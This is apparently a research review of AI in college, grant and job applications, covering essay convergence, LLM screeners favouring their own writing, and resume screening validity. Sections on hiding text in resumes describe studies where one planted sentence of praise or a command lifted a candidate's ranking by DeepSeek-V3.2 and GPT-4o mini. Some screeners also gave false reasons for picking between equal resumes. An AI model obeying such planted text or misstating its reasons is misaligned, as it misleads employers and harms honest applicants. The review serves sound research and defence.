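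The additional NIH papers seem to be mostly ordinary ones. The study found no significant increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year, but such papers are rare, so even a proportional increase would be hard to detect. The study's measure of these papers rises with grant size about 0.4 times as much as its measure of all papers. If the same ratio held for AI involvement, the coefficient would be about 0.11. The estimate is 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.14, so a proportional increase remains possible. For the top 1%, the estimate is slightly below zero, which better fits the researchers' interpretation that the additional papers are mostly ordinary.

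Qian and colleagues suggest that AI speeds up writing about research more than doing it. A chatbot can draft a paper in an afternoon, but a study of aging in mice still takes as long as it did before. This would explain the small gain in publications, though a renewal with a working laboratory would also produce papers sooner than a new project.

### Other changes since 2022

The evidence that AI causes convergence is strongest for college essays, where an experiment and a before-and-after comparison both support it. *Impersonal Statements* also reports checks that rule out earlier trends and pandemic effects, but such checks are less effective at ruling out other changes that came at nearly the same time as ChatGPT.

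One such change came in June 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* but still allowed colleges to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. From the 2023–24 cycle, some applicants had a new reason to write about identity and adversity. If many did so, their essays would have become more alike in theme even without chatbots. The effect would be strongest among applicants from racial minorities, for whom *Impersonal Statements* found more convergence. But a change in themes would not obviously explain why the words also became more varied. In the experiments, AI help produced both changes.

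The timing of the convergence could help separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the ruling. Applicants in the 2022–23 cycle all wrote before the ruling, and most wrote after ChatGPT's release or shortly before it. The ruling could not have caused any convergence in that cycle, though any convergence would probably be slight, since few students had used a chatbot by then. Essays by applicants to universities in other countries would also be a useful comparison, because those applicants had access to ChatGPT but no reason to respond to an American court.

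The applicant pool also changed. When colleges stop requiring test scores, different students apply, which may make the essays more or less alike. *Impersonal Statements* found the same pattern within demographic groups, so a shift in the mix of those groups is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out changes within a group, such as more of its members coming from schools that teach the same essay formula.

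For grants, the most obvious rival explanation is that agencies' priorities changed, since scientists follow funding priorities whether or not they use AI. Controls for the starting year remove changes that affected everyone equally, but not those that affected some scientists more. If the scientists who adapted their projects to new priorities fastest were also quick to adopt chatbots, chatbot use would be correlated with following those priorities.

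Research on AI itself raises a similar problem. If a biologist added machine learning to a project in 2024, the proposal would resemble the many AI projects that agencies had recently funded, and the biologist may well also have used a chatbot to polish the abstract. The researchers removed AI-related technical terms when they estimated AI use, so that a word like "transformer" wouldn't be mistaken for a sign of ChatGPT, but the proposal's topic would still make it resemble other AI projects. Dropping AI-related projects from the analysis altogether would be a better test.

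No direct evidence supports any of these alternatives, and explaining all the findings would take several of them. Essays and grants converged in different ways, under different rules, and for readers who wanted different things. The most obvious change they have in common is the spread of chatbots. It is reasonable to conclude that AI caused at least part of the convergence in essays. The evidence also links AI use to conventional projects in grant proposals, but it is still unclear which leads to the other.

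### Human readers

Applicants in these studies were mostly writing for people. Few universities seem to have scored essays with software in those years. Yifan Qian told Northwestern University, in *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, that as far as the team knows, both agencies rely on human peer review for grant proposals. Applications can therefore converge without an AI screener.

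Human readers may still encourage convergence. Qian speculates that AI-assisted proposals did better at NIH because reviewers there reward incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and chatbots help proposals fit this template. Kellogg Insight adds that NIH may prefer applications with strong preliminary results, which favors work already under way.

College essays offer a more direct test, because experts rated them for creativity in research described by To Vima. Varied vocabulary was the best predictor of a high rating, ahead of varied ideas and distinctness from other essays. An applicant who uses a chatbot to enrich the vocabulary of an ordinary essay may therefore seem more creative to such readers. But in Lee and colleagues' data, signs of AI use were associated with worse results. Admissions officers judge more than creativity, and they may distrust polish that the rest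 of an application doesn't match.

The researchers also trained an AI evaluator on the experts' creativity ratings, and it too gave higher ratings to essays with more varied words. It still did so when they gave it increasing numbers of other essays for comparison, which should have made unoriginal ideas easier to spot.

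## Controlled tests of which writing AI screeners prefer

College essays and grant proposals grew more alike while most of their readers were people. To find out what kind of writing raises a language model's scores, researchers have it score different descriptions of the same candidate. These tests show what applicants could gain by writing for a model, whether or not any have done so yet.

### Two summaries of one person

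Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 resumes that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before language models were common. They removed the short summary from each resume and had nine models write a new one from what remained. Each model then compared its own summary of a person with one written by a human and had to name the stronger.

The first measure of bias is the difference between how often the model picks its own text and how often it picks the other. If it picks its own with probability $p$, then

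$$\text{bias}=p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

Eight of the nine models had a bias between 26% and 98%, meaning they chose their own summary 63% to 99% of the time. But this measure counts a preference for better writing as bias, so the second measure comes from a regression that controls for length, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matches the rest of the resume. On the second measure, the bias was 67% to 82% for six models and much lower for the three smallest.

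A bias of 82% means that the model chose its own text about 91% of the time, and a bias of 67% means about 83%. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a news brief from an institute with which Xu is affiliated, mistakenly gives 67% to 82% as how often models selected their own resumes, and Pagan and colleagues make the same mistake. A model that chose its own text 67% of the time would have a bias of only 34%. The range has also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 gave 68% to 92%.

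Even the adjusted measure may not isolate style. The evaluators saw only the two summaries, without a job advertisement or the rest of the resume. In one example, the applicant's own summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and some experience with networks. GPT-4o's version lists a degree from Ohio State, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. An evaluator looking for skills and experience has good reason to choose the second summary because it contains more of both. The regression controls for this difference in content only indirectly.

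Xu and colleagues avoided most of this problem in a second test, where they asked the models to polish the human summary without adding or removing any claims. The table below compares the two tests using the paper's regression coefficients.

| Evaluator | Bias, new summary | Own text chosen | Bias, polished summary | Own text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 49% | 74% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 89% | 69% | 84% |
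| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 89% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 84% | 54% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 83% | 63% | 82% |

The preference remains in the second test, though it is much weaker for GPT-4o and Qwen. This test is closer to what many applicants do with a chatbot, so its figures are probably the better guide.

Xu and colleagues also checked some of the pairs against human judgment and found that models often chose their own summary even when people preferred the human one. The check was small, with 18 people each judging 30 pairs and three people judging each comparison. Unlike the models, these people could open the full resume, so they were better able to notice what a summary left out.

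Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut LLaMA's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Having the evaluator vote alongside two small models with little bias reduced the bias further.

### Favoring itself or favoring AI

A model that picks its own summary over a human's may favor its own writing in particular or chatbot writing in general. Applicants would benefit from finding out which model an employer uses if it favors its own writing; otherwise, any good chatbot will do.

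To separate the two, Xu and colleagues had three of the models choose between their own summaries and each other's. Positive numbers in the table mean the evaluator favored its own text.

| Evaluator | Other writer | Raw bias | Adjusted, new summaries | Adjusted, polished summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28% | +12% | +23% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | −18% | −21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69% | +16% | +8% |
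| LLaMA 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7% | +2% (not significant) | +6% |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 70B | +45% | +5% (not significant) | −25% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +2% | −3% (not significant) | +33% |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o both favor DeepSeek's summaries over GPT-4o's. On polished summaries, all three evaluators, including GPT-4o, favor the other models' text over GPT-4o's. This looks like a shared preference. After adjustment, only DeepSeek and LLaMA each significantly favor their own text over the other's, and only on polished summaries. The effect is small, since a bias of 8% means a model chooses its own text 54% of the time.

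With human judgments as the standard of quality, LLaMA did favor its own writing over GPT-4o's, by 12.9%. The paper's 95% interval of 12.4% to 13.4% is implausibly narrow, because with about 90 human judgments, sampling error alone would be closer to 20 points in either direction.

Studies of other tasks also disagree about how much self-preference remains after controlling for quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The paper therefore compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses a similar model's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten newer judges ranged from 1.09 points in favor of their own text to 0.90 points against it. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers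 controlled for other differences.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that self-preference did persist. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did, so a model can be biased toward its own text without ranking it first.

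Evidence on whether models favor AI writing in general is also mixed. No controlled test covers grant proposals; the closest are two studies of research papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), GPT-5.5 gave papers written by language models an average score of 5.77, compared with 5.44 for matched papers by people. Human annotators then judged the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most favored the machine-written paper. They chose the human paper in 57% of cases and the machine-written one in 33%. This sample probably exaggerates how often people and models disagree, because it included only the most extreme pairs.

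*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) offers another explanation for such gaps. It found that AI reviewers are lenient toward weak papers, whether or not AI helped write them. Weak papers are more often written with AI help, so this leniency can look like favoritism toward AI-assisted writing. Among accepted papers, the AI reviewers did not treat the two kinds differently.

### How much a matching model helps

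The most widely repeated result of the resume study is that applicants who use the same model as the employer are 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. This range comes from a simulation. In each run, Xu and colleagues pooled the human-written and AI-written summaries of five people, and the evaluator had to pick four of the ten. They ran this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, and the gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

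The paper's appendix gives the prompt and a chart for each evaluator, but it never defines the percentage, which could be a ratio or a difference. Four of ten summaries succeed, so the average chance is 40%. Given that average, the two readings imply the following chances for AI-written and human summaries.

| Reading | At 23% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| AI version's chance is that much higher in relative terms | 44% against 36% | 49% against 31% |
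| The two chances differ by that many percentage points | 51.5% against 28.5% | 70% against 10% |

The first reading fits the usual meaning of "more likely". But Xu and colleagues also describe a difference of 98 percentage points in the pairwise tests as "98% more likely", so the second reading is possible.

On either reading, the simulation does not test whether using the same model as the employer helps more than using another chatbot, because the pool contained no other model's summaries. People writing unaided also produced half of the summaries in the pool, and an applicant would gain less from using a chatbot if all their rivals used one too.

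All nine models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and employers now use newer ones. The experiment by Pagan and colleagues tests more recent models and gives the evaluators more to read, but it includes no human-written letters.

### Eleven writers and nine evaluators

Pagan and colleagues had nine models score each candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, on the letter alone, and on both together. The nine models scored everything four times, which produced 414,000 evaluations. Because each candidate had letters from eleven models, the researchers could see how much a candidate's score depended on which model wrote the letter.

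When evaluators saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by GPT-4o mini came next at 0.44 above, while those by its successor, GPT-5 mini, scored 0.12 below. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored lowest, at 0.53 below. The choice of model could therefore change a candidate's score by almost a full point.

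With the CV added, the evaluators had less need to rely on the letter, and the largest advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12. GPT-5 mini rose to joint first, and GPT-4o mini slipped to 0.05 below average. The evaluators also agreed less about which model had written a candidate's best letter, with the average rank correlation falling from 0.63 to 0.27. They still agreed closely about which candidates were better (0.91).

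This also matters for the resume study, whose evaluators saw only the summaries. If a full resume reduced the effect of style as much as the CV did here, the preference for AI summaries would be much smaller in practice. Pagan and colleagues cite the resume study to argue that their own estimates are almost certainly too low, because applicants who don't use AI do even worse. That is less certain than they suggest, because nobody has shown that these applicants are still at a disadvantage when the evaluator sees the whole application.

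The models' preference for their own letters was small but more noticeable when the CV was present. It was strongest in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5 mini and 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favor its own letters.

The employer's choice of screener also mattered. The choice of writer influenced Gemini 3.5 Flash more than any other evaluator when they saw only letters, but less than any other when they also saw the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 became the most influenced once the CV was added. An employer that audits screeners on letters alone could therefore choose the wrong one.

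### How many candidates lose their place

Pagan and colleagues tested whether a difference of a tenth of a point could change who gets an interview. They ranked the fifty candidates for each job by CV score and called the top 25 strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters from one model and the weaker candidates letters from another, and counted how many strong candidates dropped out of the top half.

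Even when everyone used the same writer, 7.6% to 9.5% of strong candidates dropped out, depending on the model. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the scoring, though a letter may also give an evaluator good reason to change a candidate's score.

The worst combination was strong candidates using Llama 3.1 8B and the others using DeepSeek V3.2, which added 7.3 percentage points to that baseline, or about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates. For some individual evaluators, the worst case was 12.8 points, or about 3.2 candidates.

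The figure of 1.8 is the largest from 110 combinations, and it requires every strong candidate to use the weakest writing model and every weaker candidate to use a good one. In a real applicant pool, both groups would use a mix of models, and many of the gains and losses would cancel out.

Pagan and colleagues interpret the results as a disadvantage for people who can't pay for AI. They use two small models that run on a laptop to represent this group. But applicants without a subscription can usually use a free online chatbot, which is easier than installing a model and often better. The experiment does not compare free chatbots with paid ones.

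### The pull of the job advertisement

Pagan and colleagues measured twenty features of each letter, such as length, readability and emotional tone, and estimated how each was related to the score. For evaluators who saw only the letter, they left out its similarity to the CV. Of the other nineteen features, closeness to the job advertisement, measured by embedding similarity, was most strongly related to the score. A letter one standard deviation closer to the advertisement scored about 0.83 points higher, compared with about 0.30 for readability, the next strongest feature. All nine evaluators gave higher scores to letters closer to the advertisement, with estimates from 0.60 to 1.10.

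GPT-4o mini's letters stayed closest to the advertisement and were also among the most successful when evaluators saw only the letter. Because the comparison is between letters written for the same candidate, this supports the idea that closeness itself raises the score.

However, the 0.83 probably overstates the effect. Candidates who suit a job have CVs that resemble the advertisement, and letters that a model writes from those CVs resemble it too. Part of the estimate may therefore reflect evaluators rewarding suitable candidates. Once the researchers accounted for the job, the evaluator and the candidate's CV score, all the text features together explained only another 3.7% of the variation in scores when evaluators saw the letter alone, and 0.4% when they saw the letter and the CV.

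A reward for closeness to the advertisement gives everyone who applies for the same job a reason to move toward the same text. Suppose each letter's embedding has length 1 and a similarity of $s$ to the advertisement. The rest of the letter, after taking out what it shares with the advertisement, has a similarity of $\rho$ to the rest of another applicant's letter. The similarity between the two letters is then

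$$s^2+(1-s^2)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, raising $s$ from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the similarity between the letters from 0.55 to 0.75. If $s$ is 0.9, the similarity is 0.87. This can happen even if the applicants don't copy each other or use the same chatbot.

Applicants as a group wouldn't gain much either. If one of two equally good applicants writes a letter that follows the advertisement more closely, that applicant scores higher. If the other does the same, they are level again, but neither can return to a more personal letter without falling behind. An employer wouldn't remove this incentive by switching to another of the nine evaluators, because they all reward closeness to the advertisement.

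Showing the evaluator the CV weakens this pull. Evaluators then reward closeness to the candidate's own CV about as much as closeness to the advertisement, at roughly 0.60 points each. Applicants for the same job have different CVs, so rewarding closeness to the CV favors letters that differ from one another. This reward may also explain why GPT-4o mini lost its advantage, since its letters were closer to the advertisement, relative to the CV, than any other model's.

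Letters for strong candidates were about equally close to the CV and the advertisement, while letters for weaker candidates were closer to the advertisement. This was true of all eleven models that wrote letters. An evaluator that sees only the letter therefore rewards closeness to the advertisement, which chatbots supply most readily to weaker candidates. Consistent with this, the average score gap between strong and weaker candidates was smaller with letters alone (1.89 points) than with CVs alone (2.25).

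These tests don't show that applicants have adapted to AI screeners. The similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 between letters for the same job arose without any feedback from a screener. Each figure also compares letters that a single model wrote from the same instructions, so letters from applicants who use different chatbots and prompts would probably vary more. The resumes that Xu and colleagues used are even older. A test of adaptation would have to show applicants how a screener scores them, let them revise, and measure whether their texts become more similar.

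Pagan and colleagues may have increased the reliance on the advertisement by matching CVs to jobs themselves instead of using real applications. Real applicants usually have a reason for wanting a particular job, so they can write something that is in neither the CV nor the advertisement. No recruiter judged the candidates or the letters. "Strong" meant that the CV scored well with a model or, in other parts of the study, that its embedding was close to the advertisement's.

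### Do screeners notice qualifications?

Favoring resumes that closely match the job advertisement can be reasonable. If a job requires SQL, a resume that mentions SQL matches the advertisement more closely and is also better evidence that the applicant can do the job. To test whether models respond to qualifications, researchers have built sets of resumes in which they know which applicants are better qualified.

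In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 186 real job descriptions and generated a resume for each that met exactly the requirements. They then made weaker versions by deleting one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared the resumes in pairs and could decline to choose.

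The better models usually picked the stronger candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs on average, and most of its errors were refusals to choose. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, as many applicants for a competitive job may, it was right 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had generated the resumes. GPT-4o mini was right only 50% to 59% of the time.

On resumes that real people had posted on Reddit, the models' share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average, and Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly only 43% of the time. The models were also less accurate on soft skills such as passion or curiosity (81% correct) than on educational credentials (85%).

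When two candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline to choose. Most models chose one anyway in more than a tenth of cases where the resumes contained signs of race or gender. Some gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

Roy and colleagues used a similar method with newer models and asked for the judgment in different forms. They prepared 210 resumes for 14 jobs in India and had four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, evaluate each resume 20 times. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the resumes and agreed with the intended ranking about 81% of the time.

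Scores from 0 to 100 reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic resume an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the model did so every time, even without the three required qualifications.

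Direct comparisons depended heavily on the order of the resumes. All four models chose the stronger candidate more often when that resume came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that resume came first. Xu and colleagues shuffled the order, so this should not bias their averages, but it can still bias the result when an employer compares each pair only once.

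The models were also better at detecting added qualifications than missing ones. When Roy and colleagues gave them a checklist of qualifications, all four reliably detected the ones the researchers had added, but their detection rates for missing requirements ranged from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). With some screeners, an applicant may therefore gain more from naming an extra skill than they lose by lacking a required one.

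Neither study tests resumes that borrow the advertisement's language without adding a qualification. Such a test would show whether a screener responds to applicants' suitability or just to familiar words. The models also could not check claims, so a resume that lists Docker, a common programming tool, only because the advertisement does would look the same to them as one from an applicant who has used it.

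## Hidden text and self-promotion aimed at AI screeners

Applicants who expect a language model to read their resumes can try to raise their scores in ways that have little to do with good writing. An accountant who moves her payroll experience to the top because the advertisement mentions payroll is tailoring her resume honestly. If she adds a sentence calling herself outstanding, she gives no new qualification. She goes further if she adds text that is hidden from the recruiter, which may contain real skills, invented ones, praise or a command to the screener.

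In Resume Genius' *Job Seeker Insights Report* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US job seekers, only 9% said they don't tailor their resume, and 36% had exaggerated by listing a skill they planned to learn later. Hidden text is harder to count than these visible changes because applicants have reason to deny using it and recruiters can't see it.

Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text planted in a document to steer a language model away from its assigned task. Studies of hiring use the term more loosely, and some apply it to hidden keywords or plain self-praise.

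### What real resumes contain

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 resumes from the hiring platform hireEZ. They used fixed rules to find text that a human reader would probably miss, then had GPT-5 judge whether it looked like an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The rules flagged about 2% of resumes, and GPT-5 judged the text in roughly half of those accidental, leaving 2,030 resumes (1.03%) with apparent attempts to influence screening.

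The researchers call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but it also flags some resumes wrongly. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 86% of flagged resumes contained an attempt at manipulation, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. They also inspected 100 resumes that two different detectors had cleared and found no attempts. A sample that small can't rule out attempts in up to 3% of cleared resumes, so the true share could be as high as 4%.

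In the two collections of resumes that the researchers studied, 90.5% and 95.7% of the cases flagged for hidden text contained only keywords or claims, most often lists of skills. Hidden instructions to the screener appeared in about 140 resumes, or one in 1,400. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, therefore exaggerates when it reports that 1% of resumes contained hidden instructions.

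Hidden keywords also predate current AI screeners. Zhang and colleagues found them in resumes from 2019, when applicants could only have meant them for keyword searches and simpler matching software. Some applicants had copied the job requirements into their resumes as hidden text. This makes the text processed by a program that reads the whole file more similar to the advertisement, and so more similar across resumes, although a recruiter would see no change.

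General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on these resumes because they look for commands. In a test on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text, two of these detectors found only 5 and 7 of the 100. A third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the resumes without hidden text. Zhang and colleagues did better by looking for text that a person wouldn't see. The detector they used for their main figures would cost about $20 to run on 200,000 resumes, which employers can afford. A second detector, which compares images of the pages with the text that software extracts, would cost about $2,680. Neither can detect visible self-praise, because it appears to both recruiters and software.

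### A falling share and a rising count

The larger collection, from employers' applicant tracking systems, covers July 2019 to December 2025. The share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The other collection, from a product that matches applicants to jobs, begins in July 2024. The share with hidden text there fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0% by late 2025.

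Kingery nevertheless reports that the number of such resumes in the matching product rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, and quotes Neil Gong, one of the researchers, on how quickly the tactic is spreading. But if the count rose sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the total number of resumes must have risen about tenfold. The count therefore grew because there were more resumes overall. Employers have more cases to deal with, even though an applicant in late 2025 was less likely to hide text than one in mid-2024.

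Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of detection caused the later decline, but they didn't test either explanation. A tenfold increase in a product's volume probably also changes its mix of applicants, which could change the share even if nobody's behavior changed.

### Does it work?

Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to compare with the resumes, and for ethical reasons they didn't try the hidden text on working screeners. So their study doesn't show whether anyone gained from hiding text.

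Individual accounts differ on whether hidden text helps applicants. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, describes a recent graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications. After adding hidden prompts, she got six from about 30. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference for an applicant picked at random, but applicants who tried the trick and failed have less reason to tell a reporter. It is also unknown whether language models screened her applications. A recruiter at the software company Commercetools said that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects candidates who use it.

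The best experimental evidence comes from *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini, ranked ten invented resumes for an IT support job, with no ties allowed. In some rounds, one resume contained an extra sentence that praised the candidate or told the model to prefer them, but added no qualifications. The models received plain text, so the results apply both to visible sentences and to hidden ones that screening software extracts.

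All ten candidates in one pool had five years of experience, while the other pool was split evenly between candidates with five years and candidates with ten. The table shows how many places a candidate rose on average when only that candidate added anything. The second column gives the largest possible average rise, assuming the model otherwise ranks everyone with ten years of experience above everyone with five.

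| Who adds the sentence | Largest possible rise | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, command | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A more experienced candidate in the mixed pool | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A less experienced candidate in the mixed pool | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among equally qualified candidates, a single sentence of praise moved a candidate almost to the top of DeepSeek's ranking. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o mini, but the model often followed the command.

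Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation has less effect on average when candidates differ in quality, and that less experienced candidates only occasionally overtake more experienced ones. The results for praise fit this conclusion. DeepSeek ranked a less experienced candidate who added praise about fifth on average, and a more experienced candidate who did the same between first and second.

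It doesn't fit DeepSeek's response to commands. Without the command, less experienced candidates must rank eighth or higher on average, so a rise of 6.5 places puts them between first and second. They must usually have overtaken all or nearly all of the five candidates with twice their experience. More experienced candidates gained less only because they were already near the top.

These effects are probably larger than an applicant could expect from most real screeners. When a model has to rank ten equal candidates without ties, an extra sentence may be enough to put one of them first. A screener that scores each resume separately doesn't have to break ties. Baxi and colleagues also didn't test a neutral extra sentence, so some of the gain from praise among equal candidates may come simply from being different. The invented resumes shared one template and differed little except in years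 of experience, whereas real ones give a model much more information to compare.

The difference between the two models matters because applicants rarely know which one an employer uses. It also suggests that a second judge could limit the damage when one is misled. But the experiment tested only two models, one of them from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how newer screeners would respond.

### When everyone adds the same sentence

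Baxi and colleagues then let more of the ten equal candidates add the text. With DeepSeek, the gain shrank steadily as more did so. When eight or more had added it, hardly any of them ranked higher than they would have if nobody had.

Suppose the screener always puts candidates with the extra sentence above those without it. If $k$ of the ten use it, they share the top $k$ places, and their average rank is $(k+1)/2$. The average without any manipulation is 5.5, so the average rise is

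$$5.5-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{10-k}{2}.$$

If one applicant uses the sentence, that applicant rises 4.5 places. If five use it, each rises 2.5 places, and if ten use it, none of them rises. The number of interviews stays the same, and if everyone has the sentence, it no longer helps the screener choose between applicants.

Each applicant would still have a reason to use the trick even after it stopped benefiting applicants as a group. In this simple case, a candidate who stays honest while the other nine add the sentence falls to tenth place. Adding it too brings the candidate's average rank back to 5.5, a gain of 4.5 places. The gain is the same however many rivals use the trick, even if none do. Only the risk of being caught, or a screener that ignores the text, changes this incentive.

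Honest applicants lose most when the practice is common but not universal. If five of ten otherwise equal applicants use it, the other five drop by an average of 2.5 places, and the screener ends up sorting applicants by their willingness to manipulate it.

If everyone uses the trick, applicants in a mixed pool might be ranked by experience again. Baxi and colleagues didn't test this, because in each round of their mixed pool only one group added text, either the more experienced or the less experienced.

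How much an applicant could gain from hidden text therefore depends on how many others use it. If 1% of resumes contain it, an applicant who uses it in a pool of ten will usually be the only one, and the trick, if it works at all, will have close to its greatest effect. If 41% contain it, the pool will have about four users, and the average rise in the simple case falls from 4.5 places to 3.

### One percent or 41 percent

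Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that 41% of the US job seekers it surveyed "admit to using prompt injections", which it describes as hidden text designed to get past AI filters. Of the rest, 52% said they were considering it. The survey covered 4,136 people in the US, the UK, Ireland and Germany, including 1,200 US job seekers. The announcement doesn't give the wording of the question, the period it covered or how Greenhouse found its respondents.

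By contrast, Greenhouse estimated from its own records that 1% of the resumes it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick of this kind, according to The Star. That estimate agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in another company's data.

Part of the gap arises because the survey measured the share of people who had ever used hidden text, while the scans measured the share of resumes that contained it. Someone who tried it once and then sent fifty ordinary resumes could truthfully say yes. But if users and non-users send equally many resumes, 41% of people using hidden text would put it in only 1% of all resumes if users hide text in an average of about one resume out of 40. The graduate who told reporters about her success used it in about 30 of 90 resumes.

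Even if the detector missed as many cases as the hand check allows, only about 4% of the resumes contain hidden text. The share was also low among technology resumes, between 1.0% and 1.3%, though applicants in that field might be expected to know the trick.

Many respondents may have understood the question differently. Chatbot users are familiar with the word "prompt", and 74% of the US job seekers in Greenhouse's survey used AI. Some may have said yes because they had prompted ChatGPT to add keywords from the advertisement to their resume, which is ordinary tailoring. This is a guess, but it would bring the 41% closer to what other surveys find about visible changes to resumes.

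Hiring managers' answers are more consistent with the lower figure. In the same survey, 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompts in resumes. At the measured rate, about one in 100 resumes would contain hidden text, and a manager could easily overlook it. If 41 in 100 did, far more managers should have noticed.

Scans have found different rates of hidden text. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, told the reporters that it detects hidden text in about 100,000 resumes a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Its applicants may behave differently, or it may count harmless text that GPT-5 would have excluded in the hireEZ study. Some applicants may not know that their resume contains hidden text. Tianlong Chen, another of the hireEZ researchers, told Kingery that it could have come with a template.

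The scans are better evidence of the share of resumes with hidden text than the survey is, because they don't depend on how people understood a question. To find out how many people have ever used hidden text, researchers could run a survey that describes the practice in plain words and asks about a fixed period, then run a detector on the last resume each respondent sent.

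## When many employers use the same screening model

If several employers use the same screening model, a hidden sentence that gets an applicant past it at one employer will probably work at the others. If the model misreads an accountant's resume, the accountant also loses a chance at every employer that uses it. Large employers often share a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used Hirevue's algorithms in May 2023.

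### Ten chances or one

Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, and each has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is

$$0.5^{10}=\frac{1}{1024},$$

so about one good candidate in 1,000 gets no interview. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the first decision settles the other nine, and half of good candidates get no interview. If five employers share a model and the other five judge independently, she has six separate chances, and the figure is 1 in 64. (Within one employer's panel of LLM judges, shared errors likewise reduce the number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges the panel is worth.)

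The example covers only errors. Employers can also agree on a correct decision, as when ten hospitals all turn down a nurse who has no license. A count of people whom every employer rejects therefore includes both mistaken and correct rejections.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues have the best data on real decisions. From December 2018 to December 2022, pymetrics' algorithms evaluated 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The algorithms scored only applicants' results in 12 or 16 short games, not their writing. The software reused those results for any other pymetrics position the applicant sought within 330 days, so playing the games while distracted could hurt someone's applications for most of a year. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that sending more applications through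 the same system brings no new evaluation.

Only 42 models served more than one company, because pymetrics usually trained a model for each client on games played by at least 50 current employees in the role. Even so, rejections clustered, and 10% of the people who applied to four positions got a negative recommendation for all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten.

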